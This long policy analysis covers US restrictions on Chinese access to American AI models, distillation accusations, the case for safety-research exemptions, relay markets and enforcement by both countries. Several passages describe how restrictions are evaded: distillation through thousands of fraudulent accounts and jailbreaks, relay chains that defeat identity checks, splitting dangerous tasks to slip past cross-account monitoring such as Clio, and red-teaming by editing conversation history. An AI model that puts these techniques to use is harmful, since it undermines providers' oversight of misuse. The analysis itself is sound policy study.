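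The evidence that Chinese companies distil American models is now strong, but how much they gain from it is less clear. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), the disclosures do not measure the role of distillation in China's wider AI sector. Even Just Security, in an article arguing for sanctions, acknowledged in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one company's work.

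In July, the White House alleged that Moonshot had improperly used Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to build its Kimi K3 model, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been on general release for less than three weeks because of the June order. Fable 5 could have contributed to the later stages of training, but hardly to the whole model. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, credited much of Kimi's success to talent, infrastructure and resources, according to DW.

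### Replies from China

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them, and Alibaba did not immediately comment on the June letter. Most replies have come from the Chinese government. Its embassy called the White House memo's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

After the accusation about Kimi K3, China's Commerce Ministry said that the claims had no evidence or legal basis, and pointed to the very short interval between the releases of American and Chinese models. It also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to the translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

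Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) develops the same reply. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built Alpaca and Vicuna partly from outputs of OpenAI's models, and the American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Cursor example is weak because Moonshot had published the model's weights for others to build on. A closer parallel is Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab trained using data generated by Kimi K2.5, according to Asia Times.

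These examples are a good answer to the claim that distillation is theft in itself, but a weaker one to the complaint about thousands of fraudulent accounts, which the ministry did not address. The ministry has a point about the law. Osmonbekov says US export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, and Anthropic itself has suggested that Congress clarify that distillation attacks are illegal.

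The US government has threatened penalties anyway. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions and export blacklisting would be "on the table", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). By mid-October the government had not blacklisted any of the companies over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

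### Foreign subsidiaries

A foreign subsidiary with access to Claude could pass the answers on to its parent company in China. Chhabra testified that Chinese companies had been "freely accessing frontier American AI" through subsidiaries while still subject to Chinese security laws. Neither the testimony nor Anthropic's announcement names a subsidiary or estimates how many there were.

The evidence that Chinese companies go abroad for computing power is better. Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on export-controlled American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. This is possible because US export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. This practice makes Anthropic's claim about subsidiaries plausible, since these companies have the same reason to seek models abroad.

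Chhabra also argued on commercial grounds that American AI should not help Chinese apps and platforms win customers around the world. On this view, a subsidiary that used Claude only to run a shopping app would be a problem even if it never shared data with the state.

The ownership rule is much less useful against the distillers. They used false accounts and commercial resellers, and the largest campaigns Anthropic has reported came after the rule took effect. The rule closed a legal route, so it mainly affects subsidiaries that identify themselves honestly.

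### Why an exemption for researchers is difficult

None of Anthropic's main policy documents on China discusses an exemption for safety research, so its possible reasons for refusing one have to be inferred, mostly from what it has published about distillation.

Safety research resembles distillation in the pattern and content of its requests as well as their number. Anthropic describes the signs of distillation as huge volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts and content that is valuable for training. A laboratory that tested 500 harmful questions with 20 jailbreaks, making five attempts at each combination, would send 50,000 requests (500 × 20 × 5), nearly all variations on a few templates. That is about a third of the traffic that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. Safety researchers also often use one model to grade another's answers, and they ask models to write out their reasoning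 so they can check it. DeepSeek's accounts made both kinds of request, and Kratsios listed jailbreaking among the distillers' methods.

Research use still differs from distillation. A laboratory can work from one account in its own name, while the distillers spread their requests over hundreds or thousands of accounts, and a jailbreak study does not require 13 million exchanges. A provider could therefore approve named researchers and cap their usage. The cap might have to be low, since Anthropic counted DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as part of an industrial-scale campaign.

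Checking that applicants are real researchers would not be enough, because some Chinese institutions both study AI safety and build models. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory does both, and Z.ai, one of the six companies the US agencies named, grew out of Tsinghua University. A group could collect a model's answers for a safety paper and later train its own model on them, or the state could demand a copy of the answers. Anthropic would be unlikely to find out either way.

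Anthropic has evidence that distillers exploit access meant for researchers. In February it tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it called the pathways "most commonly exploited for setting up fraudulent accounts". This is the closest it has come to arguing against an exemption. The policy researcher Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against making their products easy to use.

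The defences can also affect researchers in supported countries. According to Zhou, Anthropic has restricted users' ability to edit conversation history so that Claude's reasoning is harder to extract. Some red-teaming methods insert invented answers into that history, so the restriction could hinder legitimate tests.

### The claim that an American lead helps safety

Anthropic also argues that keeping China behind would make cooperation on safety more likely. In *2028*, published in May 2026, it estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It wrote that the United States and its allies might be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping distillation.

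Anthropic gives two main reasons for wanting a large American lead. The first is that it would relieve the pressure of a close race, which would push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly and make governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The second is that it would give Washington leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance. Anthropic says it supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts, and that this dialogue is most likely to succeed when the American lead is large.

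It also cites evidence that Chinese companies do less about safety. Only three of 13 leading Chinese AI laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. In a US government test that used a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese models close to the frontier, but they do not show that a larger American lead would make Chinese companies more careful.

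The main objection is that the restrictions could damage the cooperation they are meant to encourage. They cut Chinese safety researchers off from the models that the two sides would need to discuss, and make it easier for people in China to dismiss safety as a pretext. Fudan University argues that the United States is using security concerns to exclude competitors. The article does not discuss Anthropic's claim about dialogue, so the connection between them is an inference.

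A country that is far behind may also cut corners to catch up, and it has little reason to accept limits that would keep it behind. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to their first treaty limits on strategic weapons in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. Anthropic gives no example of a large lead bringing a rival to an agreement.

Even if Anthropic is right about the value of a lead, blocking researchers probably adds little to that lead. Chhabra said the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap is its access to advanced chips and the tools to make them. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases and expects to take 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A university that sends 50,000 requests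 for a jailbreak study is unlikely to affect China's progress nearly as much.

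## The case against the restrictions

Critics make two arguments against the restrictions and often conflate them. The safety argument is that the restrictions keep out people who would find dangerous flaws in the models. The strategic argument is that the restrictions push users towards Chinese models and so strengthen the industry they are supposed to slow down. If only the safety argument is right, OpenAI and Anthropic could respond by admitting researchers and keeping everyone else out. An exemption for universities would do little to address the strategic argument, which is mostly about paying customers.

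### Outside testing as a shared good

The safety argument has four premises:

1. A flaw in a widely used model can harm people in any country.
2. Outside testers find flaws that the developer's own staff miss.
3. A large share of the world's machine-learning researchers work in China.
4. Testers elsewhere would not find everything that these researchers would find.

If all four are true, excluding China leaves some flaws unfound, and Americans bear part of the cost.

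*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for outside testing. It lists flaws that outsiders found in models after release, including weaknesses in languages with little training data and ways to remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples) through the developer's own API. It also argues that a company's safety team may be too small and too uniform to represent its users around the world.

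Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly. The companies' terms prohibited much red-teaming, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper concerns researchers who already have accounts and does not discuss China. Its argument for wider participation applies to China fairly naturally, but its remedy does not, because a promise not to close accounts does not help researchers who are not allowed to open them.

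Companies have been slow to respond. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support that March, according to the Federation of American Scientists. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic safety research after reading a draft of the paper. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which sells security testing, published a voluntary framework for its customers, but its announcement does not mention regional restrictions.

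Researchers in both China and the West have argued more broadly that safety is a shared interest. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Gardels) describes a meeting in Venice between Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known Western AI scientists. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) develops the idea in more detail. Its co-authors include governance scholars at Oxford, Cambridge, Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, though they may not all agree with every point.

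A public good, such as a stable climate, is something that nobody can be stopped from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Knowledge about safety is close to a public good. If a tester in Beijing finds a jailbreak and Anthropic fixes it, every Claude user benefits. Access to Claude is closer to what Blomquist and colleagues call a "club good", like a satellite network, because Anthropic can refuse it. The framework therefore explains why everyone gains from testing, but it doesn't follow that a company must let everyone test.

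*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes a similar case for cooperation between rivals. It compares AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete but collaborate on safety information and standards, and it includes risk evaluations among the areas where rivals could work together. However, the comparison doesn't necessarily support giving rivals access to models, because Airbus can learn from Boeing's accident data without testing Boeing's aircraft. Anthropic could likewise publish safety findings for Chinese researchers without giving them an API key.

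Other writers have criticised restrictions on access more directly. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes "technological blockades", along with geopolitical competition, as a trend that affects global cooperation. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence that governments would need in a shared crisis, though it was about the June 2026 order and mainly concerned America's allies. RUSI said that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated.

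### Are there enough testers elsewhere?

Defenders of the restrictions can accept that outside testing matters but argue that plenty of capable testers remain. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) provides evidence for both sides. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, which suggests that Americans value their Chinese colleagues' contributions. But most American research on AI safety has no foreign co-author, and much of it would therefore continue without Chinese collaborators.

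The effect of excluding researchers in China depends on how hard a flaw is to find. Suppose 100 teams would like to test a model, 30 of them in China, and each has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that all 100 miss it is 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). Without the teams in China it is 2.8%, which is still small. If each team has only a 1% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that every team misses it is 37% with the teams in China and 49% without them.

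These numbers are invented, and the calculation holds only if the teams work independently. But researchers read the same papers and try the same attacks, so another team adds less than calculated unless it brings something different. Teams in China could bring language skills, for example. Many people outside China can test a model in Mandarin, but far fewer can do so in Zhuang, which has millions of speakers, nearly all in China. An attacker anywhere could use translation software to exploit a weakness in such a language.

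Testing also benefits the public only if testers report what they find. Longpre and colleagues wrote that researchers who fear suspension sometimes delay disclosure or share results only with close contacts. Someone who uses Claude from Beijing in breach of the rules has even more reason to keep quiet, because a report to Anthropic could reveal the account. The restrictions may therefore suppress reports even from researchers they fail to keep out.

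A harder objection is that safety research can also improve a model's abilities, as Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge, so a government may reasonably hesitate to share it with a rival. According to *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* (Shen, 2026), Anthropic faced a version of this problem when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. The model's classifiers flagged questions about frontier model development, as well as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. AI researchers around the world objected, and Anthropic backed down on part of its plan.

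The safety argument is plausible, but nobody has shown how large the loss is. The examples in Longpre and colleagues show that outsiders find flaws, but not which flaws remain unfound because researchers in China lack access.

### The migration offers of June 2024

The strategic argument is that blocked customers can buy from other suppliers, who then gain revenue and experience with real users. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Martin Chorzempa said that export controls in general encourage the development of alternative suppliers. He gave the example of rare earths, which other countries are now looking to mine themselves.

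Chinese companies saw the opportunity immediately. Within about two days of OpenAI's warning emails, several had announced offers for its customers. Lu, TechNode (2024) and Pandaily's *OpenAI Cuts Off API Supply to China* (2024) recorded the terms:

| Company | Offer to OpenAI's customers |
|---|---|
| Zhipu | 150 million free tokens: 50 million for GLM-4 and 100 million for GLM-4-Air |
| Baidu | 50 million free tokens for ERNIE 3.5, plus an amount matching the customer's OpenAI usage; free fine-tuning and help with moving, until 25 July |
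| Alibaba | 22 million free tokens |
| 01.AI | A half-price plan for those who switched |

Tencent, SenseTime, Moonshot and Baichuan also courted these customers. Zhipu told developers that its model "fully benchmarks against OpenAI's product ecosystem", according to Daily Sabah (2024).

A token is a small unit of text, and 1,000 tokens are about 750 English words. If each request and answer in a 50,000-request jailbreak study used 1,000 tokens, the study would need 50 million tokens. Zhipu's offer of free tokens would have covered that three times over, but only for a study of Zhipu's models. A developer who wants a working chatbot can replace GPT-4 with GLM-4, but testing GLM-4 does not show whether GPT-4 is safe. The free tokens therefore do not restore the testing at issue in the safety argument.

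The offers were also part of a price war that had begun before the block. In May 2024 Alibaba cut some prices by up to 97%, and Baidu made two of its lighter models free for businesses, according to Fortune (2024). Baidu's June offer listed free access to those two models. OpenAI's decision gave Chinese companies a good opportunity to run promotions, but they would probably have kept cutting prices without it.

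### What users did next

Nobody appears to have published figures on how many OpenAI customers accepted the offers. Experts quoted by the South China Morning Post at the time predicted that the block would spur local alternatives, but the newspaper's owner, Alibaba, was one of the companies making offers. Lu compared the block with Google's departure from China in 2010. Baidu's share of the search market rose from under 60% in early 2009 to over 70% in mid-2010, although much of that period came before Google left.

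Lu found that developers on social media were unconvinced that Chinese models could immediately replace OpenAI's. Their willingness to pay for VPNs or relay services suggests they considered the American models clearly better. A Chinese technology outlet estimated that local models could replace GPT in 80% of common uses, but it was unclear how the outlet reached that number.

After Anthropic introduced its ownership rule in September 2025, Zhipu (now Z.ai) released a migration toolkit within hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. To switch, customers only had to replace the web address to which their programs sent requests, according to Telecomlive's *China's AI startup Zhipu offers plan for Claude AI users to migrate* (2025). Yet users in China continued to reach Claude through relay services, according to KrASIA's *Anthropic's China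 ban seen as low impact* (2025).

Accounts differ on how much business was at stake. CGTN's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities* reports that the lawyer Nicholas Cook expected a modest commercial effect, partly because the affected groups had already been choosing Chinese tools. But an Anthropic executive put the cost in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". If that is right, Chinese-controlled customers were still buying a lot of Claude, and some of that money may have gone to Chinese developers instead.

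Demand for Claude was still strong in 2026. Ant Group and ByteDance reportedly reached it through overseas entities and cloud services (Chang 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*). In research from May 2026, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab documented relay services openly selling access to Claude on the shopping site Taobao (cited in TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*).

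Alibaba's ban on employees using Claude Code, effective 10 July 2026, is the clearest recent case of a switch. The tool had become popular among programmers in China despite Anthropic's restrictions (AsiaOne, *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says*, 2026). Alibaba acted after users discovered hidden code that could help identify people linked to China. Developers said the code could also identify people affiliated with Chinese research laboratories (Hsiao, *Alibaba reportedly bans Claude Code for employees, citing security concerns*, 2026). Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, said the code was an experiment against unauthorised resellers and distillation, and that the company had already planned to remove it (ChinaTechNews, *Alibaba Prohibits Employees from Using Anthropic's Claude Code*, 2026).

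Alibaba told its staff to use its own tool, Qoder. This partly supports the substitution argument, since the hidden code was a way of enforcing the restrictions. But the ownership rule had been in force for ten months by then, and the staff stopped only when Alibaba ordered them to.

Outside China, the argument is about whether the June 2026 order frightened customers away from American companies. The security researcher Niels Provos said that such curbs push companies towards cheaper Chinese open-weight models, according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*. In the opinion column *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, Lo (2026) predicted that most foreigners would settle for "good enough" Chinese models and noted that Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase had cut off their Hong Kong bankers' access to Anthropic's models.

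In the week before Fortune (2026) reported on the order, Chinese companies supplied the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that offers models from many developers. The order took effect only towards the end of that week, so it can hardly explain the ranking. Fortune attributed Chinese models' popularity in developing countries to their balance of price and performance.

The restrictions can also both help and hurt Chinese developers, by sending them customers while denying them American models to learn from. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Shen that Chinese developers might find it "nearly impossible" to use Fable 5 to speed up their own work, though a month later the White House alleged that Moonshot had done so. The extra customers may also be worth less to a company that is short of chips, because serving them takes computing power it could use for training.

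### Reactions in China

Chinese officials have objected to the restrictions in general terms. When journalists asked about the 2025 ownership rule, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that he was unfamiliar with the details but that China opposed "politicizing trade and sci-tech issues".

Others welcomed the restrictions. In June 2024 Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the security company Qihoo 360, called OpenAI's block an opportunity for companies to move to Chinese models. Liang and Hu (2025) described the ownership rule as part of America's suppression of Chinese technology but said it would not hold China back, in *Anthropic's Ban Fails to Curb China's Booming AI Industry*, published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. They argued that Anthropic would lose revenue and the experience of serving a huge market. Much of their evidence that the ban would help China was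 Reddit comments, which are weak support for a claim about a whole industry.

In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributed about 40% of the decision to leave Anthropic to the company's "anti-china statements", especially its description of China as an adversarial nation. Yao believed that most people at Anthropic would disagree with that description. This is a single case, but it suggests that a company can lose staff as well as customers because of how it justifies its restrictions.

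The responses in 2026 were sharper. Fortune reported that one Chinese AI company, apparently referring to the June order, said "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". After Anthropic closed many China-linked accounts that summer, the commentator Zhang Guobin predicted a lasting split in the global AI industry and a "strategic" opportunity for open models in Sputnik's *从禁运芯片到封禁账号* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with its own interest in criticising American technology policy. Zhang also accused Anthropic of breaking its transparency promises by hiding the detection code, a complaint that does not depend on whether the restrictions are justified.

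By July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry had spent a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). Such limits could hinder Western safety researchers in much the same way that Western restrictions hinder their colleagues in Beijing.

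### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

Some of the dispute is about values, such as how far a company should go to help its own country. The rest turns on questions that evidence could in principle settle:

- Do the blocks actually keep researchers in China away from the models? If most get around them, fewer flaws go unfound, but the blocks also protect less and leave providers unable to see who their users are.
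- Can researchers who use unofficial routes be sure which model they are testing?
- How much can they learn from open-weight models instead, and do the findings carry over to Claude and GPT?
- Would testers in other countries find the same flaws, and how much does the work lose when Chinese and Western researchers cannot run the same experiments?
- Do Chinese developers gain more from the customers they pick up than they lose when they cannot study or copy American models?

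## Do the blocks keep researchers out?

Many people in China still use Claude and GPT, so the blocks do not keep everyone out. It is unclear how many researchers they stop, because nobody appears to have surveyed researchers about this. The evidence consists of a few individual cases, some interviews and general remarks about who buys access. It suggests that an academic who wants help with code can usually get it. A laboratory that has to justify its spending and describe its methods in a paper probably faces a bigger obstacle.

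### The routes people use

The simplest route is a personal account and a VPN. People in China can generally use ChatGPT this way if they also have a foreign phone number and an international payment method, according to WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* (2026). A Claude account is harder to keep. Anthropic closes accounts it suspects people in China control, and users often report suspensions despite taking the same precautions.

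Some academics use Claude despite the blocks. Qian (2026) mentioned in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, a detailed study of the relay market, that she could still reach Claude from mainland China through a VPN. WIRED spoke to academics in China who preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code, though it is unclear how they reached it.

Chinese companies have also gained access through overseas affiliates and cloud providers. Ant, the payments company, gave its employees corporate Claude accounts through an intranet connected to its Singapore entity, according to the Financial Times report excerpted in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. ByteDance began letting engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions this year but did not arrange access itself, five employees said. There seems to be no public case of a Chinese university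 getting access through an affiliate or cloud provider.

These methods break Anthropic's terms but not American or Chinese regulations, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. That may not hold for individuals, since *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* lists unauthorised ways around China's firewall among the activities that may be illegal. A company that connects to its own foreign office probably faces less legal risk than a professor using a commercial VPN.

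Relay services are the fourth route, and the one sources most often connect with universities. Qian lists professors and students among the customers, based on informal conversations. In August 2026, *AI中转站的生死一梦*, an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), described students who bought cheap access for coursework. It also claimed that countless researchers had used relays to evaluate models, but gave no figures and named no laboratory.

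One researcher, Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has spoken publicly about using relays. Liu used them because they were convenient and later studied their security, according to China Newsweek's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026). California is a supported region, so relays evidently also attract researchers who have legal access.

### How the relay market works

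Customers pay a relay in yuan through a Chinese payment app. The relay, usually on a server abroad, sends their requests to Anthropic or OpenAI from its own accounts. Legitimate services such as OpenRouter also pass on requests, but they have agreements with the developers.

Qian describes a chain of small businesses:

- Suppliers obtain accounts in bulk. Others sell them what they need to do so, such as foreign phone numbers, payment cards and ways past identity checks.
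- Relay operators pool the accounts, spread customers' requests across them and replace those that the provider closes.
- Customers include individual developers, companies and people who build apps. Some buy wholesale and resell on Taobao.

Almost no one runs the whole supply chain, so if Anthropic closes one relay, the account suppliers and customers remain, and another operator can quickly take its place. Separate firms specialise in replacing closed accounts within 24 hours, according to 안 (2026), in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, a Korean column that draws on reporting by The Information.

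Relays are also cheap to start. An operator whom China Newsweek calls by the pseudonym Mo Li estimated the cost at 2,000 to 5,000 yuan, or roughly $300 to $700. The magazine also describes a factory worker with no technical background who built a relay by following a tutorial and took in thousands of yuan on a typical day. In one ordinary office building in Haidian, a Beijing district with many universities and technology companies, six of about 30 tenants sold access to American models, according to 안.

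Qian reports that agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people who will pass identity checks in person. This claim also rests on informal conversations and desk research, but traders have done something similar before. They sold iris scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30 each, for use with the identity project Worldcoin. People who sell their faces to pass identity checks may later find that criminals have used their faces to open bank accounts.

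### Why access costs a tenth of the official price

Relays usually charge one yuan (about 14 cents) for tokens that cost $1 from Anthropic, according to Qian, and some charge 10 cents or less. A laboratory could therefore run a $1,000 experiment for about $140. Chinese traders explain the discount with the phrase "one fish, three meals", meaning that a relay makes money from the same customer in three ways.

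**Cheap accounts.** Suppliers collect the free credit that Anthropic gives new users, buy other people's unused quota and exploit discounts for companies and universities. They also share flat-price monthly subscriptions among customers. Mo Li said dozens of people might use one account in a day. Some suppliers use stolen credit cards, so their accounts cost them almost nothing. Willison (2026) adds that some resellers route requests through other companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots, so those companies pay for the usage.

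Subscriptions can explain only part of the discount. Suppose a relay pays $200 a month for a subscription and resells the usage at 10% of the official price. To break even, it must get usage worth $2,000 a month at official rates. At 3%, the lowest price Mo Li had seen, it would need about $6,700. Mo Li considered prices below 10% of the official rate a sign of illicit supply.

A relay operator can serve a cheaper model under the name of an expensive one, or overstate how many tokens a customer has used. According to 钛媒体, a relay might record 10,000 tokens as 20,000 or 30,000. If a customer is charged a tenth of the official price per token but billed for three times the tokens they used, they pay 30% of the official price.

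The relay can keep every question and answer that passes through it. These logs are valuable for training other models, especially when they show how programmers solved real problems. According to Qian, several Chinese developers have said that relays offer cheap access only to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs.

In May 2026, Qian documented the relay market's structure, its prices and how openly it operated well, but she could not verify that relay operators were systematically collecting and selling logs, or who was buying them. She found datasets of Claude's reasoning on the open web, but could not tell where they came from. She also found it difficult to verify the share of accounts bought with stolen cards.

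Stronger evidence on the logs came in September. According to 안, Anthropic accused the Chinese company SenseTime of buying records of relay users' conversations with Claude from a data vendor. Anthropic also alleged that MiniMax ran a relay through a separate company that did not disclose the connection, and that relay sold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. (안 discloses a business relationship with MiniMax in Korea.) If Anthropic is right about SenseTime, such logs have at least one buyer, but that does not show how many relays sell them.

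The possible sale of logs should especially worry safety researchers. A team that tests jailbreaks through a relay gives the operator its prompts and the answers that show which ones worked. The operator could sell them long before the team reports the flaws to Anthropic.

### How many relays there are

The security company Team Cymru published the best available count of relays in September 2026. It confirmed 10,867 in eight days of scanning data, and the number later grew to more than 80,000, according to *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans* (Markovic, 2026). Nearly all of the first 10,867 ran one of two free programs, with 9,456 using the newer program and 1,353 the older.

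These server counts give little idea of how many people use the servers. One business can run many servers, and some of the 80,000 may have closed while Team Cymru was counting. The Information estimated the number of sellers at thousands to tens of thousands, according to 안.

Team Cymru also examined traffic to 304 relays in the United States. More than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them, or about 13 per relay. Over eight days in late August, these users uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than seven. The number of users is unknown because an address may belong to one person or to a whole office or campus. It is also impossible to tell from this data which users were at universities and which were at companies.

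Seventeen relays sent requests directly to Anthropic, with 58 times as much data going out as coming back. Team Cymru thought this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but it could not read the requests. Coding tools might produce a similar pattern, because they often send long files to the model and receive short edits.

Qian points to Singapore's Claude use, which was the highest per person in the world in April 2026, as another possible sign of hidden use. Some of it may come from people in China who connect through Singapore, but Singapore is also a rich city with many technology companies, so it is hard to say how much.

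### Anthropic's enforcement

Anthropic's identity checks initially seemed likely to cut off many users in China. In April 2026, Osawa wrote in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that Anthropic had "quietly flourished in China" because companies circumvented its rules, and that this might soon change. But WIRED reported that users were posting their impressions of Fable 5 on Chinese social media as soon as Anthropic released it that June. An Anthropic spokesman told the magazine that the company used a range of evolving detection systems and had worked to disrupt relay networks.

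On 2 July, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was moving to close the workarounds at Ant and ByteDance, according to Investing.com's *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026). The hidden code in Claude Code was an earlier attempt to do so. Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar said it dated from March and that stronger safeguards had since replaced it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides of the Pacific*.

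These measures are more likely to work against a company like Ant than against relays. Anthropic can identify a corporate account in Singapore, find out who owns the customer and close the account. Many employees then lose access at once, and the company has its reputation and other business with American suppliers to protect. Relay operators expect to lose accounts and budget for replacements. Team Cymru has given the providers the addresses of the relays it found, which may help them for a while, but new servers are cheap. The relays in its first count were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so pressure on one host would not achieve much.

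### China's enforcement

The Chinese government has its own objections to relays. On 8 June 2026, the Ministry of State Security (2026) warned that some relays leaked or sold users' data, passed off weak models as strong ones, planted malicious code or sent data abroad without the required security assessment. Personal information, trade secrets and state secrets could leave the country this way.

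The ministry advised people to choose authorised platforms, remove sensitive details before sending anything and report suspected theft of state secrets. *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险 防范要点请牢记* (方, 2026) reproduced this advice in full. The ministry did not tell people to stop using American models, and even listed a way past network and provider restrictions among the conveniences of relays. It said the market included both legitimate and unreliable operators, according to *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026).

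Police had already acted against at least one operator. In May 2026, a Shanghai man known online as Guapi announced that he was closing his relay. Police had detained him for 37 days over how he got access to models, China Newsweek reported. He was on bail, expected a conviction and could not refund his customers. Other operators closed their relays when they heard the news.

The lawyer Shao Shiwei told the magazine that Chinese courts could treat bypassing a foreign provider's access controls as breaking into a computer system. An operator with monthly sales of 500,000 yuan and more than 10,000 users could face three to seven years in prison. Shao did not mention customers. China's rules on public AI services also target sellers, so a professor who buys access for research is probably at much less legal risk than the seller, unless the requests contain protected data.

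Police and internet regulators have cracked down harder on relays since the start of 2026, according to 钛媒体. People in the trade estimated that 60–70% of the relays users could find online disappeared in the three months after May. The article relies heavily on one pseudonymous trader and acknowledges that no official count exists. The estimate also seems hard to reconcile with Team Cymru's figure of 80,000 servers in September. Both could be right if relays stopped advertising or moved to new web addresses, which the article says they often do.

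Chinese regulators also questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. In September, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned all seven companies that Anthropic had accused of distillation, then concentrated on these two and visited both, according to 안. Beijing had largely tolerated the use of American models until then. 안 suggests it changed course because the two companies had forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude, including police and surveillance data.

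China's crackdown could eventually do more than Anthropic's to close the relay route. One operator told China Newsweek that suppliers have begun to require resellers to hold a Chinese internet licence. But Shao said that no licence makes it lawful to resell Claude or GPT in mainland China. If the authorities enforced this consistently, the surviving relays would mostly offer Chinese models, which researchers can use anyway.

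### What relays hide from the provider

Qian's main objection to the blocks is that they push users into a market where American companies cannot monitor them properly. An AI company tries to prevent misuse by screening requests, identifying who sent them and closing the accounts of people who break the rules. Qian argues that relays undermine all three measures, and that someone who wanted help with a biological weapon could plausibly use the same methods as a programmer in Shanghai.

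She overstates her point about screening when she writes that the relay operator controls inference, the running of the model. If a relay forwards requests to Claude, the model still runs on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, so Anthropic can read and refuse a request whoever sent it. If the relay secretly sends requests to another model, Anthropic doesn't see them, but they don't involve any misuse of Claude.

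Her argument about identity is much stronger. Anthropic sees the relay's address and account instead of the user's, and many customers' requests arrive mixed together. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a catalogue of attackers' techniques, makes the same point about mixed traffic. If a relay assigns each request at random to one of 100 accounts, two requests from the same person have only a 1% chance of coming from the same account. Anthropic's Clio system looks for patterns across accounts, and it once caught a network producing search-engine spam with similar prompts. But Qian expects it to struggle when someone divides a dangerous task into harmless-looking parts.

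According to SOCRadar, the security firm Mandiant found that a group of attackers it calls UNC5673 used two of the programs used to run relays. Closing an account does little to hinder such a group, because a relay can move the group's requests to another account.

Anthropic can still learn a lot from what people send. It found footage from hundreds of street cameras in Chengdu among the requests that Moonshot forwarded, uploaded by someone it suspected of links to the Chinese military, according to 안. The user believed Moonshot's own model was answering. Anthropic also disrupted a suspected Chinese government-aligned intelligence operation, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026). These are cases that Anthropic caught, so they do not show how many it missed.

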